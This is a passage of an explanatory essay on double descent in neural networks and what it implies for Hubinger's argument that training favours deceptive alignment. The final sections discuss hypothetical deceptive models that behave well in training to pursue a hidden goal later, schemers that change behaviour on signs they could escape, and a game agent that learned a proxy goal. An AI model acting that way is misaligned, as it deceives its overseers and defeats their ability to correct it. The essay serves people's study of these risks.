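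Each new feature therefore adds a coefficient to fit until the threshold, after which the number of fitted coefficients stays at $n$ and new features only improve the combinations of features being fitted. Curth and colleagues reran Belkin's random-feature experiment on handwritten digits and separated the two effects. Fitting more combinations produced an ordinary U-shaped error curve, while improving a fixed number of combinations made the error fall. They could move the peak or create several peaks by switching between the two at different points.

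"A U-turn on Double Descent" (2023) adapted a classical measure of how many parameters a method effectively uses when it makes predictions on new inputs. This number stops rising past the interpolation threshold, and when error was plotted against it, the double descent curves became more traditional U shapes.

The proof is sound, but the peak still appears when someone keeps adding features and runs the standard fit. Moving it requires limiting the number of combinations by hand, which is a form of regularization. The result is better read as showing that a linear model with more parameters is not always more complex, which gives Hubinger some support. But effective parameters do not measure description length, and the analysis does not cover neural networks.

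### Why error can peak during training

These explanations compare finished models, so they don't cover the case that puzzled Shah most, in which a single network's error peaks partway through training. Several groups have since explained this peak as a result of the network learning some features faster than others.

*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) derives the test error over time for a linear model that learns from data generated by another linear model. The features the model learns fastest lower the test error at first and then begin to overfit. Meanwhile, the slower features start to fit, and the error falls again. In effect, each group of features has its own U-shaped error curve, and the sum of two such curves with different timing can have two descents. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*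 (2024) extends this analysis to two-layer linear networks and derives a condition that the data must meet for the second descent to occur.

The best evidence comes from experiments that removed the peak. In 2020, Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz did this by adjusting the step sizes of different layers so that the layers learned at matching speeds. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, removed it in two ways. Taking the slow features out of the inputs made the final model worse, while changing the training dynamics produced a final model as good as with standard training or better.

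This answers Shah's objection to peaks over training time. If the second descent happens because the network learns useful features later in training, SGD does not have to memorize the noise again in a better way.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that the same process explains grokking. In grokking, a network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training data but stays near chance on new examples for a long time, and then learns to generalize. In their model, a network is a set of patterns, and pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly at time $t$ with probability

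$$p_i(t)=\frac{m_i}{1+e^{-a_i(t-b_i)}}$$

where $m_i$ is the most the pattern can achieve, $a_i$ is its learning speed and $b_i$ is the time of its fastest growth. They use three patterns: a quick rule of thumb that generalizes well, a somewhat slower one that overfits, and a slow one that generalizes well and eventually wins. Changing only the maximum $m_i$ of the first and third patterns turns a double descent curve into a grokking curve.

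If model size works like training time, grokking should also appear as networks get larger. Davies and colleagues tested this with small Transformers trained on division modulo 97 and found that it does. They also found that the networks learn an early rule of thumb, that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly raises test accuracy above chance.

The link to grokking is less secure than the learning-speed explanation. The model assumes that the slow pattern generalizes well and that the network ends up favoring it, so it cannot explain either fact. Weight decay also affects the two phenomena differently. It can stop a network from learning the slow features in double descent, but it speeds up generalization in grokking. Davies and colleagues speculate that this speedup occurs because weight decay hinders memorization.

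### Compressibility

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that double descent needs no new theory. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, which allows every solution but favors some. For example, a high-degree polynomial can carry a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It will then fit a straight line if the data lie on one, and use the higher terms only when the data require them.

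To track this preference in trained models, Wilson uses effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the training loss in one direction and $\alpha$ is a constant. Directions with curvature far above $\alpha$ count as almost one, and nearly flat directions count as almost zero. With curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01 and $\alpha = 1$, three parameters have an effective dimensionality of about 2. In both a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and a linear model, this number rose up to the threshold and then fell along with test error. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites similar evidence of falling curvature past the peak in convolutional networks, ResNets and Transformers.

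Wilson argues that flat solutions take up a growing share of the parameter space as a model grows, so training becomes more likely to land on one. Under this explanation, SGD has no special role. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as SGD, and others in which researchers got competitive results by drawing parameters at random until the training loss was low. Hubinger's argument could still hold, since it depends on a preference for simple solutions, whatever the source of that preference.

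Wilson makes "simple" precise with a bound that long predates deep learning. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the training error of a function $h$, $R(h)$ its expected error on new data, and $K(h\mid A)$ the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $h$ given the architecture $A$. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h\mid A)\log 2+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

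A function that fits the data and has a short description must therefore generalize. To guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence from 50,000 examples, a network with no training errors would need a description of only about 1,400 bits. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on its length. Related bounds have been useful in practice. Wilson reports one that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

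Hubinger infers that a model is simple from the fact that it generalizes well, but the bound only supports the inference from simplicity to generalization. For example, changing a perfect classifier's answers on a random 1% of all possible inputs raises its error to only 1% but makes its description enormous, because the description has to list the exceptions. The bound still holds for this classifier but gives no useful information about it.

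Wilson has more direct evidence for Hubinger's conclusion. He reports that past the peak, larger models can be compressed to smaller sizes than smaller models with similar training error. Compressed size is closer to the "essential complexity" that Hubinger had no way to measure in 2019. Unlike Belkin's norms, it concerns description length, and using it does not require inferring simplicity from the error curve. Why larger models compress better is, in Wilson's words, "a fascinating open question".

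### Averaging over many networks

A commenter on Hubinger's first post asked whether double descent came from neural networks, SGD or both. To test this, the commenter suggested replacing SGD with a method that samples from the Bayesian posterior. If the effect remained, it would come from the functions that networks tend to represent. Otherwise, SGD would play a role.

In November 2026, Cheng and Spiegel (*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*) trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, with random labels for some or all of the training images. At each width they compared eight ordinary SGD networks with an average over approximate posterior samples. They sampled by adding noise to each training step, so that in theory the parameters visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With 20% label noise, the individual SGD networks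 showed the usual peak in test loss, but the average showed no pronounced peak.

With fully random labels there is nothing to learn, so the best prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the label, so this prediction has a loss of $\log 10$, or 2.303. At width 14, near the threshold, the average had a loss of 2.303 and the single SGD networks had a loss of 8.659. The higher loss corresponds to giving the label a probability of about 1 in 5,800, which means the single networks were making confident guesses about random labels.

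This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that the second descent shows larger networks finding a simpler rule behind the data. The loss of the single networks still fell past the peak even though there was no rule to find, and they could improve only by becoming less confident in their wrong predictions.

Cheng and Spiegel also give a theoretical reason to attribute the peak to the use of a single network. They bound the network's excess test loss by a sum of terms, one of which is the extra loss from using the best-fitting model instead of the Bayesian average. With fully random labels, the term for the mismatch between the model class and the data is zero, so it cannot cause the peak. They do not claim that the extra loss from using one model dominates in every setting. Their networks were small, and they cannot be sure that their samples represent the true posterior, although longer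 sampling runs changed the average's loss by at most 0.019.

The experiment only partly answers the commenter, because it both replaces SGD and adds averaging. Averaging ordinary SGD networks also shrinks the peak. With 20% label noise, the error of averages over 32 or 64 networks fell steadily as width increased. These networks were trained on the same images and wrong labels, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. With fully random labels, a smaller peak remained even after averaging 16 networks. The test loss of individual posterior samples would be needed to separate the effect of SGD from that of averaging.

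## Large language models and the later debate about simplicity, 2020 to 2026

Hubinger's 2019 argument concerns models with zero training error. It applies to a large language model only if that model can fit its training text, and in 2019 even image networks often did not fully fit their data. Belkin estimated that fitting ImageNet would require a billion parameters, roughly the number of images times the number of classes.

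Shah expected this gap to persist. In a comment on evhub's follow-up, he predicted that powerful AI systems would be "severely underparameterized", in which case it would not matter much whether larger models are simpler past the threshold. His main reason was the amount of data. Even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could not predict its training text perfectly, and people forget most of what they see and hear. Another commenter objected that the brain has about 30,000 synapses for every second of a person's life, so it might be able to memorize far more than it does. Shah replied that the brain also needs those synapses for other things, such as controlling movement.

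Hubinger broadly agreed with the prediction, but still thought double descent showed that larger models can do better by being simpler. He had also written in the follow-up that inductive bias matters before the threshold, because a model that has trained for only a few steps has not yet learned much from its data. That may well be true, but the experiments he relied on isolate the bias only where training error is zero.

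### Why scaling curves have no peak

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict a model's test loss from its size, its data and the computation spent on it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published such laws for language models in 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised them and found that many large models had trained on too little data. For model size alone, the law has roughly the form

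$$L(N) = c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. The loss falls with every increase in $N$, so a double descent peak would show up as a departure from the law.

A model with 800 million parameters shows why no peak appears. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes training models of this size on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 125 tokens per parameter. When all the text is unique, the model sees each token once, so its training loss is in effect measured on new text and stays close to its test loss. The paper gives a typical loss of about 2.0, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 14%, whereas a model that had memorized the text would have a loss of zero.

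More training could not close that gap. A loss of 2.0 leaves about 2.9 bits of each token unpredicted, or about 290 billion bits over the whole text. To memorize them, the model would need to store about 360 bits in each parameter, and computers usually represent a parameter with 16 or 32 bits. This estimate is rough, but Belkin's multiplication gives a far higher threshold, about five quadrillion parameters for a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

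A model half the size has a loss of about 2.2. The larger model is clearly better, but it also fits its training text better, so one cannot tell from the difference which model has the simpler solution.

### Repeated data, scarce data and fine-tuning

The peak can return when a model sees some of its text many times. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, some of which came from repeating a subset of the data. In one series, repeated text made up 10% of the tokens and the rest were unique. Repeating a large subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny one very many times, but the damage between these extremes was surprisingly large. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform almost as badly as one with 340 million parameters.

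The damage was worst when the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. The repeated text has 100 million tokens, so the model has eight parameters per repeated token, but only one parameter per 125 tokens of the full training run. A model can therefore cross an interpolation threshold for part of its data while remaining far below it for the rest.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest why training would accept such a bad trade. If memorizing the repeated tenth reduces the loss there to zero but makes the model perform like one of half its size on everything else, the average training loss is

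$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

which is slightly better than the 2.0 it would have without memorizing. Test loss, measured on unseen text, goes up to 2.2.

The number of repetitions that did the most harm also depended on model size. With 1,220 repetitions, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repetitions, performance suffered most at around a billion parameters. Test loss showed full double descent during training only when 90% of the tokens were repeats and the subset was repeated between 100 and 10,000 times. When 50% of the tokens were repeats, test loss had a long plateau instead of a bump.

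The 90% runs are also the closest of these to training on scarce data, since they mostly repeat the same text. The small translation models in *Deep Double Descent* are a purer case of scarce data, and they did have a peak. Neither result shows that a careful developer would encounter the peak. Hernandez and colleagues did not test early stopping, weight decay or other regularization, which a developer making many passes over scarce text would probably use.

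"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" (2022) also examined mechanisms inside the models, which error curves do not reveal. Transformers often contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, a general rule that works on any text. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, models performed on ordinary text like models at most 15% smaller, but on a test of copying a passage they did as badly as models a third as large. Repetition also damaged induction heads more than overall performance. Memorization seems to have displaced a compact general mechanism, which fits Hubinger's picture of what goes wrong near the threshold. The result does not show that models past the threshold contain simpler mechanisms than models that never memorized.

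Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, often uses a dataset small enough for a large model to fit easily. Hernandez and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on 45 billion tokens of Python code, to test whether the damage from earlier training on repeated text persists. Some did, but much less. At the most damaging frequency of repetition, a model trained on 90% repeats performed like one 73 times smaller. After fine-tuning, it performed like a model 1.6 times smaller that had been trained on Python from scratch.

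A different experiment is more informative about small datasets, although it could not reveal a peak because it compared training runs, not model sizes. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models performed alike on new tasks and others very differently. So if a bias towards simplicity affected which of the solutions that fit the data each run reached, it did not consistently lead to the same kind of solution.

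### From storing examples to storing features

Researchers at Anthropic watched memorization give way to generalization in networks small enough to draw. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, into two numbers and then reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

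Here $x$ is the input, $W$ and $b$ are the parameters, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On average only ten of the features in an example are non-zero.

When trained on few examples, the network gives each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space, and these directions are evenly spaced, like the corners of a regular polygon. When trained on thousands, it represents five of the features as the corners of a pentagon and barely represents the other 9,995. Test loss has a bump between these two regimes, even though the data contain no label noise. Henighan and colleagues attribute the bump to the compression, because two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features without some error.

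The bump was tiny in the original experiment. The loss peaked at about 1.01, while a network that always output zeros would have a loss of exactly 1. When the independent researcher Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment, he found the same regimes but losses as high as 5,000, and neither he nor the original team could explain the discrepancy. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, also found double descent in several variants. Jermyn's further runs suggest that these networks start to learn general features once each feature has appeared about ten times in the data, regardless of how strong the weight decay is.

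The networks memorize when they have few examples relative to their capacity, on the overparameterized side of the bump. They learn general features only when there are too many examples to store. This is awkward for Hubinger's argument because, at least in this case, extra capacity does not lead to the general solution. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens in real models.

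### What Hubinger still took from double descent

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, Hubinger (2022) makes a fuller case that training will produce deceptive models by default. He assumes that training is demanding enough that every successful model fully understands what its developers want. An aligned model and a deceptive one would then behave identically in training, and only the inductive bias would determine which one appears.

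He considers one world in which different training runs reach different solutions and another in which they converge on the same one. He discusses double descent in the second, where he compares models on simplicity (how many bits it takes to write the algorithm down) and speed (how much computation the algorithm takes to run).

To compare how simple aligned and deceptive models are, he imagines a model made of knowledge about the world, a search procedure and a goal. All successful models need about the same knowledge and search procedure, so they differ in the goal. An aligned model must specify what its developers want, or at least where to find that out, and this takes more bits as the task becomes more complex. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out from its knowledge that behaving well in training will get it more coins later.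 It is therefore simpler than the aligned model, but slower because it has to do that extra reasoning.

A bias towards speed might then protect against deception, but Hubinger thinks it would make models uncompetitive. He cites the translation experiment from *Deep Double Descent*, where the smallest network that fits the training data is the fastest and has the worst test loss on the curve. He infers that real-world data follow rules that are simple rather than fast to compute, so developers who want good generalization will move away from a speed bias.

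The observation is correct, but the explanations of the peak do not support the inference. In the three-example regression, the error peaks at the second example and then falls, even though running the model takes the same amount of computation throughout. Picking the smallest network that fits puts a developer at that peak, where the model cannot avoid amplifying label errors. A milder preference for less computation, or an average over many small networks, would not necessarily put the developer there.

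An audience member asked Hubinger whether he would be more optimistic if double descent turned out to be irrelevant, and he said that it was only "a piece of evidence about the problem". He also predicted that if training could consider models in order of simplicity, double descent would disappear and the first model to fit the data would generalize best. This is plausible even when some labels are wrong, since the shortest description of such data is probably the true rule plus a list of exceptions. A test would have to use a stand-in for description length, such as compressed size.

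### Loops

A commenter on the 2019 follow-up by evhub challenged the premise that optimizers are simple in the sense relevant to neural networks. A search procedure can be written as a short program because it repeats the same cycle. A basic feedforward network uses each weight only once per pass, so each repetition needs its own weights. If one cycle takes 1,000 bits to specify, a program that runs it ten times needs little more than 1,000 bits, but the network has to learn 10,000 bits' worth of weights.

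Transformers apply the same weights to every token in parallel, so within one pass they also need separate layers for steps that depend on each other. Recurrent networks are the exception because they can reuse the same weights for those steps.

Ten identical copies compress well, so a network that contained them would still have a short description. The objection is stronger when applied to training. Gradient descent adjusts each layer without accounting for how the others are changing, so it would have to produce the same cycle separately in ten places. Such a network might therefore be hard to reach through training, despite its short description.

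This argument is weaker when a language model writes out its reasoning. Each generated token becomes an input to the next pass through the same weights, so the model can run a long search without storing each step separately. Hubinger mentioned written reasoning in his 2022 talk for a different purpose. He thought rewarding short reasoning might make models honest on easy inputs, where deception is wasted effort, but perhaps not on hard ones.

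### The dispute over counting

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, his term for deceptive alignment in pursuit of power, discussed a counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer. It holds that schemers can have almost any goal and still perform well in training, while other models need fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers for training to find. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parodied this argument by reasoning that neural networks should always overfit, because more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than generalize.

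Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

Almost all of these get most other sums wrong, yet the trained network generalizes. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, although they can express more bad functions. The claim that they never generalize worse holds only for a particular way of scaling the initial weights and learning rate with width. The ResNet18s in *Deep Double Descent* generalized worse as width increased near the threshold.

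Tom Goldstein and colleagues provided more direct evidence by deliberately training networks to fit their training data but fail on other data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy, and its solution was often close to the bad ones in parameter space. This is good evidence that training is much more likely to reach some fitting solutions than others, and the evidence does not depend on a peak in test error.

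Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things. It should count programs, and many programs compute the same simple function. Suppose every program is $L$ bits long, a general rule needs $n$ specific bits and memorizing the data needs $2n$. The remaining bits can be anything, so the ratio of rule-following programs to memorizing ones is

$$\frac{2^{L-n}}{2^{L-2n}} = 2^{n}$$

For $n = 100$, the odds are about $10^{30}$ to one in favour of the rule. This way of counting predicts generalization, and Hubinger thinks it still favours deception because a deceptive goal requires fewer bits to have specific values.

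Someone then asked why, on this view, networks with more parameters generalize better. Hubinger answered that larger networks are, paradoxically, more biased towards simplicity. A larger network can run algorithms that take more computation, so speed matters less and simplicity matters more. He supported this with the same circular appeal to Occam's razor as in his 2019 footnote.

A critic in the thread objected that deep learning does not search over programs of different lengths, since it adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. Hubinger replied that he could easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size. He added that he would be happy to count over real network parameters, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. This is a large concession, because his argument depends on how many bits a deceptive goal would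 take in a real network.

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This argument again relies on smoothness rather than description length. It is also weak evidence about language models, because they already have to give a different answer when someone adds the word "not". Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is far more confidence than these arguments justify.

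Hubinger also wrote that he thought deceptive alignment was unlikely in models trained only to predict text, and that he worried most about the training that follows. The smooth scaling curves come from pretraining, the text-prediction stage that worried him less.

The exchange continued after GPT-5 appeared in 2025. One reviewer of the essay pointed to an agent that had learned to run to the right edge of a video game level, where the coin always was, instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free. He added that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so moving the coin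 would not expose it. But he conceded that such scheming was far beyond the game-playing agent, and he doubted that current language models should be thought of that way either.

By May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* included an explicit condition in the general counting argument, stating that the larger class is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one. The experiments with deliberately bad networks give such a reason in the case of overfitting. Researchers have not run a comparable experiment for goals, in which they would build aligned and deceptive models that fit the same data equally well and measure how often ordinary training finds each.
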